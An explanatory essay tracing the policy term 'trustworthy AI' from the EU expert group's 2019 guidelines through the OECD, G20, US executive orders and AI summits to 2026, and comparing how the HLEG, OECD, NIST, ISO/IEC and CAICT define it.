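# "Trustworthy AI" as a policy term: its origins, spread and competing definitions

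## Where did the phrase "trustworthy AI" come from, and why did the EU adopt it?

"Trustworthy AI" is the term governments and international organisations use most often for the kind of artificial intelligence they want. The European Union did the most to make it official. In April 2019 the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (HLEG), a panel of 52 experts, published the non-binding *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* for the European Commission, the EU's executive. Other governments and international bodies adopted the phrase within months.

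Governments use labels like "trustworthy AI" to signal their aims, often before anyone has settled the rules. The policy researcher Charlotte Stix (2022), in *Artificial intelligence by any other name*, compares such labels to a north star because they help people without technical training follow the discussion, though they do not replace technical definitions. Stix notes that the older labels "ethical AI", "beneficial AI" and "responsible AI", which serve the same purpose, leave room for interpretation, and that some of the people who use them may prefer that.

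Being trustworthy means deserving trust, which is different from being trusted. Stix gives the example of the "Tinder Swindler", a conman whose victims trusted him although he did not deserve it. Conversely, patients might distrust a sound medical device and refuse to use it. A government can raise trust with an advertising campaign, but making AI more trustworthy requires changing the systems or the conduct of the people who build and run them. The EU wanted both trust and trustworthiness, and its experts assumed that trustworthiness would lead to trust.

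The word "trustworthy" was used in computing long before the EU applied it to AI. In January 2002, when security flaws were damaging Microsoft's reputation, Bill Gates sent staff a memo that made "trustworthy computing" the company's top priority. *Trustworthy AI* (2021), a paper by the computer scientist Jeannette Wing, connects that tradition to AI. It starts with older properties such as reliability, security and privacy, and adds others that machine learning makes pressing, such as fairness and interpretability. Wing wrote it after the EU had published its Guidelines, however, so the paper shows that the two ideas are similar but not how the phrase reached the EU.

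China has an earlier claim to the exact words. A 2021 Chinese white paper, which the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University presents in English, credits the computer scientist He Jifeng with the first use of the term in China, though not necessarily the first anywhere. He used it in November 2017 at a Xiangshan Science Conference, one of a series of Chinese meetings on frontier research. IBM published "Principles for Trust and Transparency" in May 2018, just before the European group first met. IBM's Francesca Rossi was a member of that group, so IBM could have influenced its wording, but nothing in the group's papers credits IBM with the phrase.

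### From "trusted" to "trustworthy"

The process in Brussels began with the European Commission's strategy *Artificial Intelligence for Europe* (2018), published that April. The fullest account of what followed is *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* by Nathalie Smuha (2019), who had coordinated the HLEG for the Commission but wrote in her own name. She explains that the strategy's three pillars were more investment, preparation for social and economic change, and an adequate ethical and legal framework. To help with the third, the Commission asked the HLEG for two reports. The first was to give ethical guidance to people who develop, deploy and use AI, and the second was to advise EU institutions and member states on policy and investment.

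The experts had six months to draft the Guidelines and three more to revise them, while also working on the second report. Smuha reports heavy criticism of this deadline, some of it from members of the group. Under the group's rules, members were to adopt documents by consensus and vote only if consensus failed.

The group had no label yet at its first meeting, on 27 June 2018. The closest wording in the European Commission's *Minutes of the 1st Meeting* (2018) is a remark from the discussion groups that people need assurance that systems can be "developed and used in a trustworthy manner". A draft agenda of 29 August, the European Commission's *AI HLEG* (2018), lists "Trusted AI" as the opening session of a September workshop and describes it as "responsible and safe" AI. The slides for the workshop on 20 September, the European Commission's *First Workshop* (2018), have "robust" in place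 of "safe" and give the future Guidelines the working title "Draft AI Ethics Guidelines for Trusted AI".

The European Commission's *Outcomes of the AI HLEG Workshop of 20 September 2018* (2018) reports that some experts at the workshop preferred "trustworthy" to "trusted", because they thought it was up to people to demonstrate good outcomes from AI, which would then generate trust. This is the closest thing to a first proposal of the word in the HLEG's published papers, but the experts aren't named. They may not have been HLEG members, since people from its reserve list and some outside experts also took part.

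The suggestion was not adopted immediately. In the slides for the October meeting in Helsinki, "Trusted AI" still headed the plan for the Guidelines (European Commission, *AI HLEG Meeting*, October 2018), and on 8 November a subgroup was still working on the "Implementation of Trusted AI" (European Commission, *AI HLEG Meeting*, 8 November 2018). On 7 December the Commission announced a plan agreed with the member states, with one section headed "Develop ethical and trustworthy AI" (preserved in LINO, *Member States and Commission to work together to boost artificial intelligence*). The group released its draft under the new name on 18 December. The wording therefore changed within about a month, but no known record identifies who changed it.

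The label changed more than the reasoning behind it. Commission staff had introduced the September discussion by arguing that consumers who do not trust AI will avoid it, even where it would benefit them. The AI HLEG's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) makes the same argument, calling Trustworthy AI "our north star" because people can reap the benefits of the technology only if they can trust it. Trustworthiness was therefore partly a means to adoption from the beginning. That does not make the demand for it insincere, but it explains why a word about deserving trust appeared in a strategy for getting more people to use AI.

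### From two components to three

Under the draft, trustworthy AI should have an "ethical purpose" and also be technically robust and reliable, since people with good intentions can still do harm if they have not mastered the technology. "Ethical purpose" combined three different things: respect for fundamental rights, compliance with existing regulation, and adherence to principles and values.

The public had six weeks to respond, and more than 500 commenters did. Many objected to that first component, arguing that the group had confused ethics with law by putting legal duties under an ethical heading. They warned that this would at best puzzle readers and at worst invite the use of ethical commitments to replace or delay binding rules, which Ben Wagner had discussed as "ethics washing" in *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation*. A company might present its adherence to voluntary principles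 as if that settled its legal obligations too.

The group set up a small legal task force to go through the text and remove the risk. This produced the definition that later policy documents borrowed or adapted, under which an AI system is trustworthy only if it is lawful, ethical and robust. Robustness now has a social as well as a technical side.

| Date | Label | Components |
|---|---|---|
| September to November 2018 | Trusted AI | Ethical intent; implementation of that intent |
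| December 2018 (draft) | Trustworthy AI | Ethical purpose, including compliance with regulation; technical robustness |
| April 2019 (final text) | Trustworthy AI | Lawful; ethical; robust, both technically and socially |

The change put no new duty on anyone, because the law already applied. The draft had also said that the Guidelines were not intended to replace or deter regulation, and Smuha describes much of the revision as added emphasis on sentences that were already there. But the structure matters more than a disclaimer. The draft treated obeying the law as one part of good intentions, while the final text makes it a separate condition that ethical conduct cannot replace.

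Commenters also asked what to do when principles conflict, and the group added a section on trade-offs. It dropped the first of the draft's five ethical principles, beneficence (doing good), leaving four. From these it derived seven requirements for AI systems, down from ten in the draft.

### Red lines, long-term risks and the charge of ethics washing

Most of what is known about the arguments inside the group comes from participants, who disagree. Andrea Renda (2019), in *Europe's Quest For Ethics In Artificial Intelligence*, disclosed that he was one of the 52 members and called the Guidelines "extremely ambitious", above all because organisations would test them in a large pilot exercise. The best-known critic, Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, was also a member.

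Metzinger's main complaint concerns "red lines", meaning uses of AI that Europe should rule out. He told the journalists Klöver and Fanta, in *No red lines*, that the group had asked him and Urs Bergmann, who worked on algorithms for the retailer Zalando, to define them. The Helsinki slides support this, listing "Thomas & Urs" as rapporteurs for a part of the Guidelines called "Red Lines". The two held workshops and drew up a list that included autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automated identification by facial recognition, and AI systems that operate in disguise. Metzinger said industry members then pressed the group to delete the term. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, another insider, singled out the head of Digitaleurope, a technology lobby, who declined to comment to the journalists. Neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable" appears in the final text.

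The documents support part of this account. In October the red lines were one of four planned parts of the Guidelines. The December draft has three chapters, none of them on red lines, and its summary only advises readers to stay vigilant for "areas of critical concern". So the demotion of the red lines had begun before the public saw anything. The topics remain in the final text, which gives covert AI systems, the tracking of individuals and lethal autonomous weapons as examples of such concerns.

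Metzinger went too far when he told Klöver and Fanta that no non-negotiable ethical principles remained. In the final text, the group treats some rights and principles, including human dignity, as absolute, and says that a system should not go ahead in that form where no ethically acceptable trade-off exists. In slides for a European Parliament event in March 2019, Metzinger (2019) himself noted that such situations can arise. But the list of specific forbidden uses disappeared. This was a real loss, because anyone can check a product against a list, while a general rule about unacceptable trade-offs leaves the judgment to whoever is building the system.

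Industry held close to half the seats in the group. Metzinger counts 23 company members in his slides, alongside 19 academics and 10 people from civil society, with only four philosophers in the whole group. Klöver and Fanta add lobby associations to the companies, which brings the total to 26, exactly half. Smuha replies that adoption by consensus meant no camp could impose its views, and that any member could have written a dissenting opinion. No one did, including Metzinger. Her argument is convincing for what went into the text but weaker for what was left out, because a consensus rule also lets a determined minority block a proposal, and industry was a large minority. One would expect such a procedure to weaken a list of prohibitions.

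The other major dispute, over long-term risks, did not simply divide industry from everyone else. Metzinger and some colleagues wanted the Guidelines to cover artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines that could learn any intellectual task a human can, and systems that might develop consciousness or a morality of their own. Metzinger considered these scenarios very unlikely but thought it wrong to ignore them. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom (2019), who was not in the group, worked with him on passages that were left out of the final version. Klöver and Fanta report that two academics in the group, the AI ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, threatened to leave if the section stayed in. According to Smuha, members argued about AGI until the last hour of their last meeting, and divisions on the most controversial points often cut across stakeholder groups.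 The result was a footnote recording that some members saw such risks and many others considered them unrealistic.

Metzinger also made the charge of ethics washing, in a broader sense than the legal task force had dealt with. His slides define it as organising and cultivating ethical debates in order to delay, avoid or replace regulation. By this definition, even perfectly drafted guidelines could be ethics washing if their function was to prolong debate. Pachl supplied some evidence for the charge by pointing out that the group had broken off its discussion of legislation in November 2018, for fear of not finishing the Guidelines in time, which gave companies longer before any binding rules arrived.

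Smuha replies that critics had picked the wrong target. The Commission had asked for non-binding guidelines, and an expert group has no power to make law. Many EU laws already applied to AI, and nobody had declared a moratorium on new ones. Above all, the Commission had asked the same experts for a second report. In that report, published in June 2019, they called for exploring binding regulation to address the "critical concerns", and for considering mandatory traceability, auditability and advance oversight for AI systems that could significantly affect people's lives.

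This answers the charge that the group offered ethics instead of law. The Commission's 2021 proposal for a binding regulation, the EU AI Act, also supports Smuha. The charge of delay is harder to dismiss, because the voluntary text came first and held up work on regulation, if only by months. If the mandate excuses the group, the question of delay passes to the Commission, which had chosen the order of work. Some members remained dissatisfied after the second report. In Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, two ethicists from the group complained in 2020 that the Commission's White Paper on AI showed a failure to listen to its own experts.

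### "Made in Europe"

Metzinger also wrote in an op-ed on the Guidelines that the story of trustworthy AI was really about developing future markets, with ethics debates as "elegant public decorations for a large-scale investment strategy". The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary* reproduces part of the op-ed.

The EU was open about its commercial motive. At the AI HLEG's first meeting, a senior Commission official told members that Europe lagged behind the United States and Asia in building up investment. In December 2018 the European Commission presented its *Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which concerned AI "Made in Europe". Agence Europe's *Commission presents a coordinated plan with Member States* reported that the plan was meant to strengthen the EU's position, particularly with regard to China and the United States. Eleven days later the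 AI HLEG presented its draft as a starting point for discussing "Trustworthy AI made in Europe", and wrote of using ethics to develop "a unique brand of AI". When the final text came out, the Commission's vice-president Andrus Ansip said that ethical AI could become "a competitive advantage for Europe", in a statement reprinted in Digitalisation World's *Artificial intelligence*.

The EU reasoned roughly that Europe could not expect to outspend its rivals, but could compete on its reputation for strict rules and protecting rights. Buyers who worried about what American or Chinese systems did with their data might prefer a European product they had reason to trust. Smuha saw a precedent in the EU's data protection law, which other countries had copied.

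In *Trustworthy AI* (2023), the social scientists Krokowski and Hirsch-Kreinsen examine whether this was a real distinction or a sales device, asking how far the concept can represent a separate European or German path in AI development. For 2019, the evidence points to a sales device, at least for individual products. The Guidelines were voluntary and came without a certificate, so buyers could not tell which products followed them. Participants in the September workshop had discussed a seal for trusted AI, but saw that it would be hard to award because software can't be judged by looking at it. The assessment list, a set of questions for developers to check their own systems, had not yet been piloted.

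Commenters in the consultation also found the slogan "made in Europe" too narrow, because people in Europe need protection from untrustworthy AI wherever it comes from. Smuha compares this to European data protection law, which also applies to foreign companies. This broader position is ethically better but weakens the marketing, because once everyone who sells in Europe has to meet the same standard, meeting it no longer sets European firms apart at home. The remaining advantages are a head start for firms that learn to comply early and perhaps a better reputation with customers abroad.

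Metzinger supported the aim despite his criticism. In the same op-ed he called the Guidelines a compromise he was not proud of, but also "the best in the world on the subject". In a 2021 interview with the German academic magazine Forschung & Lehre, he described the basic European idea as "goldrichtig", exactly right. He said Europe had already lost the technological race to China and the United States in some fields, but if people could not trust those countries' products on ethical grounds, ethically trustworthy technology might be the selling point that put Europe ahead again. He also suggested combining "Trustworthy AI made in Europe" with climate protection and the EU's Green Deal.

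## How did the phrase spread to the OECD, the G20, Washington and the AI summits?

On 22 May 2019, six weeks after the HLEG published its final Guidelines, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI. The *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) begins with five "principles for responsible stewardship of trustworthy AI", applying "responsible" to people's conduct and "trustworthy" to the systems they manage. It then advises governments on policies for "trustworthy AI".

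### From the OECD to the G20

In May 2018, a month before the EU's HLEG first met, the OECD's digital policy committee agreed to set up a group to work out principles that would "foster trust in and adoption of AI". More than 50 experts from governments, companies, trade unions, civil society and universities joined. They met four times between September 2018 and February 2019, and the committee approved a draft Recommendation in mid-March. In the preamble, the member governments give reasons similar to the EU's. They call the trustworthiness of AI systems a key factor in their adoption, and hope to turn it into "a competitive parameter in the global marketplace".

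The OECD defined "AI system", "AI actors" and a few other terms but not "trustworthy AI", so readers must infer its meaning from the five principles. Smuha counts 42 countries that adopted the principles at the start, including all 36 OECD members at the time and six others.

The G20, a group of the largest economies, took up the phrase within three weeks. Its trade and digital ministers met in Tsukuba, Japan, on 8 and 9 June. The AI section of their statement (G20, 2019) is about "human-centered" AI, the term used in its heading. "Trustworthy AI" appears only in an annex, which the ministers took from the OECD and labelled non-binding. They wrote that the G20 "supports" the five principles but only "takes note of" the advice to governments, which in diplomatic language means acknowledging a text without endorsing it. They also left out the OECD's list of definitions. In return, the principles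 gained the support of China and Russia, neither of which had taken part in the OECD's work.

### Washington's own wording

By then the United States had begun using the adjective "trustworthy", though not yet the set phrase "trustworthy AI". On 11 February 2019 President Trump signed the order *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2019). It gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, 180 days to plan for technical standards to support "reliable, robust, and trustworthy systems that use AI technologies".

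That wording had an American precedent. In October 2016, under President Obama, NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, published its *National AI R&D Strategic Plan*. The plan, which had a chapter on safety and security, described the challenge as creating "AI systems that are reliable, dependable, and trustworthy". It connected this to engineering problems, such as systems that meet conditions their designers never considered, or whose programmed goals differ from the intended ones. It also observed that the complex systems people widely trust tend to be transparent, auditable and recoverable, meaning that the user can take back control. The Trump administration's 2019 update added "safe" to the list, making it "reliable, dependable, safe, and trustworthy", as quoted in Miliard's *Trump administration updates AI strategy, with emphasis on transparency, data integrity*.

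President Trump used the full phrase in the title of a December 2020 order, *Promoting the Use of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Government* (White House, 2020). The word "trustworthy" does not appear in the order's provisions, which refer repeatedly to "public trust". The order set nine principles for federal agencies, whose uses of AI had to be lawful, accurate, secure, understandable and regularly monitored, among other things. Agencies had to inventory their AI systems, then either bring those that broke the principles into line or retire them. The order exempted defence and intelligence, and gave nobody outside government a right to enforce it.

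European and American usage converged on 29 September 2021 in Pittsburgh, at the first meeting of the EU-US Trade and Technology Council. The official record is the European Commission's *EU-US Trade and Technology Council Inaugural Joint Statement* (2021). In its passage on AI, reproduced in CAIDP's *EU-US Trade and Technology Council*, the two sides affirm their "willingness and intention to develop and implement trustworthy AI", and cite their endorsement of the OECD Recommendation as proof of commitment. Stix finds it interesting that a text the EU had co-written cited the OECD and not the HLEG. A mundane explanation is that the United States had signed the OECD text and had no stake in the HLEG's, so the OECD's was the one account of trustworthy AI that both sides had already accepted.

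At its third meeting, in December 2022, the forum agreed on a joint roadmap for measuring trustworthy AI and managing risk. The roadmap included a plan for "a shared repository of metrics", according to IAPP's *EU-US Trade and Technology Council settle on AI roadmap*.

### "Safe, secure and trustworthy"

In 2023 "trustworthy" began to appear alongside "safe" and "secure". That July the White House announced voluntary commitments by seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, in a document titled "Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI". The document listed testing models before release under safety and protecting them from theft under security. It put the remaining commitments under trust, including ways to identify AI-generated content, public reports on what models can do, and research on risks to society.

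The company commitments narrowed the meaning of "trustworthy". Under the HLEG's definition, robustness is one of the three components of trustworthiness, so a system that attackers can easily subvert is untrustworthy. In the commitments, safety and security are separate goals, and trustworthiness covers only what those two leave out.

On 30 October, President Biden used the same three adjectives in the title of an executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). On the same day, the G7 group of industrial democracies published its principles for developers of advanced AI, which came out of the Hiroshima AI Process. By April 2024 the EU and the United States were using the three adjectives together, in the White House's *U.S.-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2024).

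| Date | Text | Wording | Who agreed to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Company commitments | "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI" | Seven US companies |
| October 2023 | US executive order | "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy" | The US president |
| October 2023 | G7 Hiroshima principles | "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI" | The G7 |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | "safe", and "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible" | 28 countries and the EU |
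| March 2024 | UN General Assembly resolution | "safe, secure and trustworthy" | The Assembly, without a vote |
| April 2024 | EU-US joint statement | "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI" | The EU and the US |

Biden's executive order and the Bletchley Declaration both gave "safe" more weight than "trustworthy". The first of the order's eight guiding principles is that AI "must be safe and secure", without the word "trustworthy" (Federal Register, 2023). The Bletchley Declaration, which came out of the first AI Safety Summit, hosted by Britain, was signed by both the United States and China. It puts safety first and lists "trustworthy" as one of several qualities that safe AI should also have.

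Of these texts, only the UN resolution, which the United States drafted, explains the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy". It applies the phrase to non-military systems that are, among other things, reliable, explainable, ethical, inclusive and respectful of human rights and privacy. It gives no test for these qualities, but it still explains more than the G20 did in 2019, even though many more governments had to accept the resolution.

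### Did the EU cause the spread?

Stix names Czechia, Luxembourg, Malta and the Netherlands as EU member states that put the concept of trustworthy AI into their own AI strategies or policy papers. This is unsurprising, since they had already agreed to coordinate with the Commission.

The case that the HLEG influenced the OECD is also good. Smuha reports that several HLEG experts also sat in the OECD's group, that the Commission itself was a member, and that the OECD "decided to use the same concept". She had coordinated the HLEG, so she was well placed to know but also inclined to see its influence. The dates fit, since the HLEG published its draft under the new name in December 2018, between the OECD group's first and last meetings.

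The OECD most likely took the word "trustworthy" from Brussels but developed much of the content of its principles in parallel. Its committee had asked for principles to foster trust before the HLEG existed, and it approved its draft in March 2019, some three weeks before the HLEG published its final three-part definition. Experts who sat on both groups may have known what that definition would say, and the OECD could have borrowed the two-part definition in the HLEG's December draft. But the OECD had its own structure by then. If drafts from the OECD group's autumn meetings already used "trustworthy AI", the word may not have come from Brussels.

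The evidence that the United States took the phrase from the EU is weak. Stix did a preliminary review of about a dozen American policy documents and reported that none of those published before the HLEG's draft mentioned a variation of "trustworthy AI", while several later ones did. But the 2016 research plan, which is on Stix's list, refers to AI systems that are "reliable, dependable, and trustworthy". If that does not count as a variation, neither should the very similar wording of the February 2019 order, which Stix describes as coming close to the term. The review shows that the fixed phrase became more common in Washington after 2018, but it can't separate the EU's influence from that of the OECD, whose Recommendation the United States had endorsed, or from the general growth in AI policy. Stix concedes in a footnote that the Americans may have chosen the term independently.

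The EU had brought the term "trustworthy AI" to Pittsburgh, but by 2024 it was signing joint statements that borrowed the White House and G7 wording, "safe, secure, and trustworthy".

The phrase's route to China is harder to trace. The 2021 white paper that credits He Jifeng with the term's first use there came from a research lab of the retailer JD and a government think tank, the China Academy for Information and Communication Technology (CAICT). *Beijing's Approach to Trustworthy AI Isn't So Dissimilar from the World's* (Matt Sheehan, MacroPolo, 2021) found the white paper's framework close to the OECD's and almost identical to one from the consulting firm Deloitte. The lab and the think tank had surveyed the G20 principles, White House orders, European rules and projects at IBM, so the phrase's spread to China can't be credited to a single foreign source.

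Stix concludes that the EU exercised some soft power through the term, "albeit only in description and not in content", and these objections do not refute that limited claim.

### Did repetition empty the term?

Stix's main complaint is that governments repeated the phrase but mostly left out the requirements the HLEG had attached to it. Stix compares the process to the children's game in which a whispered sentence changes as it passes along a line. The result is a "suitcase word", the computer scientist Marvin Minsky's term for a word into which people pack many different meanings. If nobody has fixed what trustworthy AI means, a government or company that promises it is hard to hold accountable, because it can always narrow the promise to fit what it has done. No law limited the use of the label when Stix was writing, so a firm could also put it on a product that had passed no checks. Stix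 half-seriously suggests writing "trustworthy AI™" for the HLEG's original version, to distinguish it from the imitations.

The G20 text is the clearest case of the term being adopted without a definition. The G20 ministers referred back to the OECD, which had not defined it either, and so in Stix's view they "completely detached themselves from the original meaning".

This criticism is right about the definition but too harsh about the content. Under the G20 annex, people harmed by an AI system should be able to challenge the outcome, with the help of "plain and easy-to-understand information" about the factors behind it. Developers and operators should keep data and decisions traceable, and manage risks at each phase of a system's life. Much of this overlaps with the HLEG's seven requirements, but the annex doesn't make them conditions for trustworthiness. Under the HLEG's definition, a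 system that fails on lawfulness, ethics or robustness isn't trustworthy, whereas under the annex people "should" do various things in ways "appropriate to the context", and a system can still be called trustworthy if they don't.

Stix fairly criticises the American order of 2020 for putting "trustworthy AI" in its title but offering no concept of it in the text. Yet the order required federal agencies to inventory their AI systems and fix or retire those that did not comply, whereas the HLEG's Guidelines defined the term carefully but imposed no obligations on anyone. The vagueness of the term is therefore a poor guide to whether a government has committed itself to something, which has to be judged from the clauses under the heading.

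A more general reply is that the looseness helped governments agree. Those that would never have signed the HLEG's seven requirements, with their assessment list, could accept a phrase and five broad principles and fill in the details later. Smuha comes closest to this view. She welcomed the spread of the HLEG's concepts because it made a global consensus easier to reach, and pointed to Chinese and Russian support as a sign that the principles appealed beyond the West. But she also called the OECD principles "relatively abstract" and left open whether the countries that had signed up would carry them out.

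Five years later the OECD (2024) concluded that its members and the other signatories were implementing the Recommendation. By then 46 countries had signed up, 41 of them with a national AI strategy, and Italy, Korea, Lithuania and Türkiye reported that theirs drew on the principles. The OECD was assessing its own work, however, and relied partly on what governments chose to report. Most of the strategies might have looked much the same without the OECD, since few governments would leave out economic growth or research funding.

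According to the review, the drafters of the EU AI Act and of the Council of Europe's treaty on AI both adopted the OECD's updated definition of an "AI system". The OECD had revised this definition in 2023 to cover systems that generate content, and it was precise enough for the drafters to adapt for binding texts with some rewording. The loose phrase "trustworthy AI" did help to gather signatures, as the reply argues, but the OECD had no definition of it for the drafters to adapt.

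### From 2025 to the end of 2026

The White House dropped the three-part formula in January 2025. Trump revoked Biden's order on the 20th, the first day of his second term, according to a note to the US Code in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. Three days later, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) called instead for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". That December, in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump described the revoked policy as Biden's "attempt to paralyze this industry".

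Trump objected to Biden's policy more than to the word "trustworthy". In July 2025 he signed an order against buying AI models that put ideology before accuracy, and the order's text (White House, 2025) presents it as "building on" his own "Trustworthy" order of 2020. An order with that adjective in its title could therefore support a rule about political bias, which nobody had in mind when the HLEG chose the word. Stix had warned about this kind of drift. Of the three adjectives in the title of Biden's order, "secure" has fared best. The fact sheet for an order of June 2026, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), emphasises cyber defence and American leadership.

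The AI summits kept the word "trustworthy" as their theme changed from safety, in Britain in 2023, to action, in France in February 2025. The Paris statement calls for AI that is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". About 60 countries and organisations signed it, including China and India. The United States and Britain refused, for reasons other than these adjectives. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not say enough about national security. A year later, at the summit in New Delhi, more than 80 countries endorsed a non-binding declaration in favour of "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI. The United States signed this one alongside China, although it had abandoned the phrase "trustworthy AI" in its domestic policy.

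The United Nations now uses the 2024 wording routinely. When the General Assembly set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025, it listed the development of "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems among the topics for discussion.

Chinese officials tend to pair trustworthiness with control. The Ministry of Science and Technology's 2021 ethical norms included an article on assuring "controllability and trustworthiness", which, as Stix notes, did not mention the EU's work. Ten government departments used the same pair in a 2026 pilot guideline on ethics reviews. *Guideline Released for Trustworthy AI* (Yao, 2026) reports that it is one of six aspects on which the departments recommend reviews focus, alongside fairness, privacy and human well-being. China was also early to test AI products for trustworthiness. In April 2021, the month the Commission proposed the EU AI Act, CAICT opened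 a "Trustworthy AI Evaluation" programme and invited Chinese companies to submit their products. MacroPolo's Sheehan expected the first tests to be crude because the concepts behind them were still so hard to define.

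## What do the official definitions require, and where do they disagree?

The bodies that have defined trustworthy AI mostly name the same qualities, such as safety, security, fairness, privacy and accountability. They disagree about what follows when one of these is missing. For example, a system that breaks the law cannot be trustworthy under the HLEG's definition, but it can be under NIST's.

### The definitions

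The HLEG built its definition in layers. At the top are the three components, lawful, ethical and robust. Below them are four ethical principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability, which means being open about what a system is for and able to explain its decisions. From the principles the group derived seven requirements, which the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) summarises:

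1. Human agency and oversight: people can make informed decisions, and someone oversees the system.
2. Technical robustness and safety: the system is accurate, reliable and secure, and has a fallback plan.
3. Privacy and data governance: the data are of good quality, and only people with a legitimate reason can access them.
4. Transparency: people know they are dealing with AI and can get an explanation suited to them.
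5. Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: the system avoids unfair bias and is accessible to people with disabilities.
6. Societal and environmental well-being: the system benefits everyone, including future generations, and its makers consider other living beings.
7. Accountability: auditors can examine the system, and people it harms can obtain redress.

The bottom layer is the self-assessment questionnaire. The HLEG published the final version, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), in July 2020 after a pilot of about five months.

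The OECD's five principles cover inclusive growth and well-being; the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. The OECD addresses most of its detailed advice to "AI actors", meaning those who play an active part in a system's life cycle. The exception is the robustness principle, which mainly describes the systems themselves. In May 2024 the member governments added that people should be able to override, repair or safely retire a system that risks causing undue harm. They also added references to misinformation and environmental sustainability, but still left "trustworthy AI" out of the list of defined terms.

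NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of its framework, lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system. The system is valid and reliable, meaning that it does its intended job and keeps doing it. It is also safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; protective of privacy; and fair, with people managing any harmful bias. NIST is more precise than the HLEG or the OECD about some of these words. It uses "transparency" for information about what happened in a system, "explainability" for how the system reached a decision, and "interpretability" for why it did so and what the result means to the user.

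Two international standards bodies, ISO and the IEC, define trustworthiness as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way. The definition appears in ISO/IEC TR 24028, a 2020 overview of the subject, and ISO/IEC 22989, a 2022 vocabulary. It has no fixed list of qualities, so which ones matter depends on the product and on who has a stake in it. A supplier also has to be able to show that its product meets the expectations.

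The Chinese definition comes from CAICT and JD Explore Academy's *White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which lists five characteristics. In MacroPolo's translation, AI should be "reliable and controllable", be transparent and explainable, protect data, have a clear division of responsibility, and reflect diversity and inclusiveness. "Controllable" is closest to the HLEG's human oversight, but it may mean more. The preface quotes a 2018 speech in which Xi Jinping called for AI's "security, reliability, and controllability" in the same sentence as national security, so the word could cover control by the state as well as by an operator.

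| Quality | HLEG | OECD | NIST | CAICT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawfulness | Yes, one of three components | Yes, as respect for the rule of law | Governance task only | Not among the five |
| Human oversight | Yes | Yes, as a safeguard for rights | Governance task only | Partly, as "controllable" |
| Safety | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly, as "reliable and controllable" |
| Security | Yes, under robustness | Yes | Yes | Partly, as "reliable and controllable" |
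| Fairness | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, as diversity and inclusiveness |
| Privacy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, as data protection |
| Explainability | Yes, under transparency | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Accountability | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, as delineation of responsibility |
| Social and environmental well-being | Yes | Yes | Assessment tasks only | Not among the five |

A column for ISO and the IEC would have the same entry in every row: yes, if the stakeholders expect it.

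### Conditions, advice and trade-offs

The definitions differ more than the table suggests, because "yes" means something different in each column. The HLEG requires a system to meet every item marked "yes" to count as trustworthy, while the OECD only recommends those items, so a system can keep the label even if the organisation neglects them.

NIST treats its characteristics as things to balance. It says that they rarely all apply in every setting, and that some matter more than others in a given situation. It gives the example of privacy techniques that make a system less accurate when data are scarce, which can affect how fairly the system treats people. Organisations can measure how large such a trade-off is, but according to NIST, measurement cannot settle how to resolve it, because that depends on the values at stake. NIST asks only that organisations resolve it transparently and in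 a way they can justify.

The HLEG also expected trade-offs, but ruled them out for rights it considered absolute, such as human dignity. Suppose a care home wants software that prevents many falls but monitors residents in a degrading way. Under the HLEG's text, preventing falls could not justify the loss of dignity, whereas under NIST's, the home would weigh privacy against safety and write down its reasons.

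NIST also limits trade-offs. It makes validity and reliability a necessary condition for trustworthiness, so a system that does not work cannot qualify, however private or fair it is. It also describes trustworthiness as "only as strong as its weakest characteristics", which is hard to reconcile with trading characteristics off freely. Both bodies therefore rule out some trade-offs, but NIST's limit is technical, while the HLEG's limits include law and human dignity. This is partly because NIST writes voluntary guidance for organisations in every sector and has no authority to decide which rights are absolute. The HLEG could start from the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, whose first article declares human dignity inviolable.

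The ISO and IEC definition shifts the disagreement to whose expectations the software should meet. An employer, a job applicant and a regulator expect different things from the same software, and the definition contains no rule for choosing between them. It works well for a contract between a buyer and a supplier, who can write their expectations down, but less well for people who never agreed to anything, such as the applicants.

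### A hiring tool that breaks a local law

Suppose an employer in New York City ranks job applicants with a tool that is accurate and secure. Experts on the employer's staff who did not build the tool have tested it for bias and found none. But the city requires an independent auditor to test such tools every year, and the employer has not hired one.

The tool fails the HLEG's definition because it is not lawful, regardless of its good test results. But the employer could easily miss this if it looked only at the seven requirements. The HLEG derived them from the ethical principles and explained in the Guidelines that it would not deal explicitly with the lawful component, so none of the seven is simply "obey the law".

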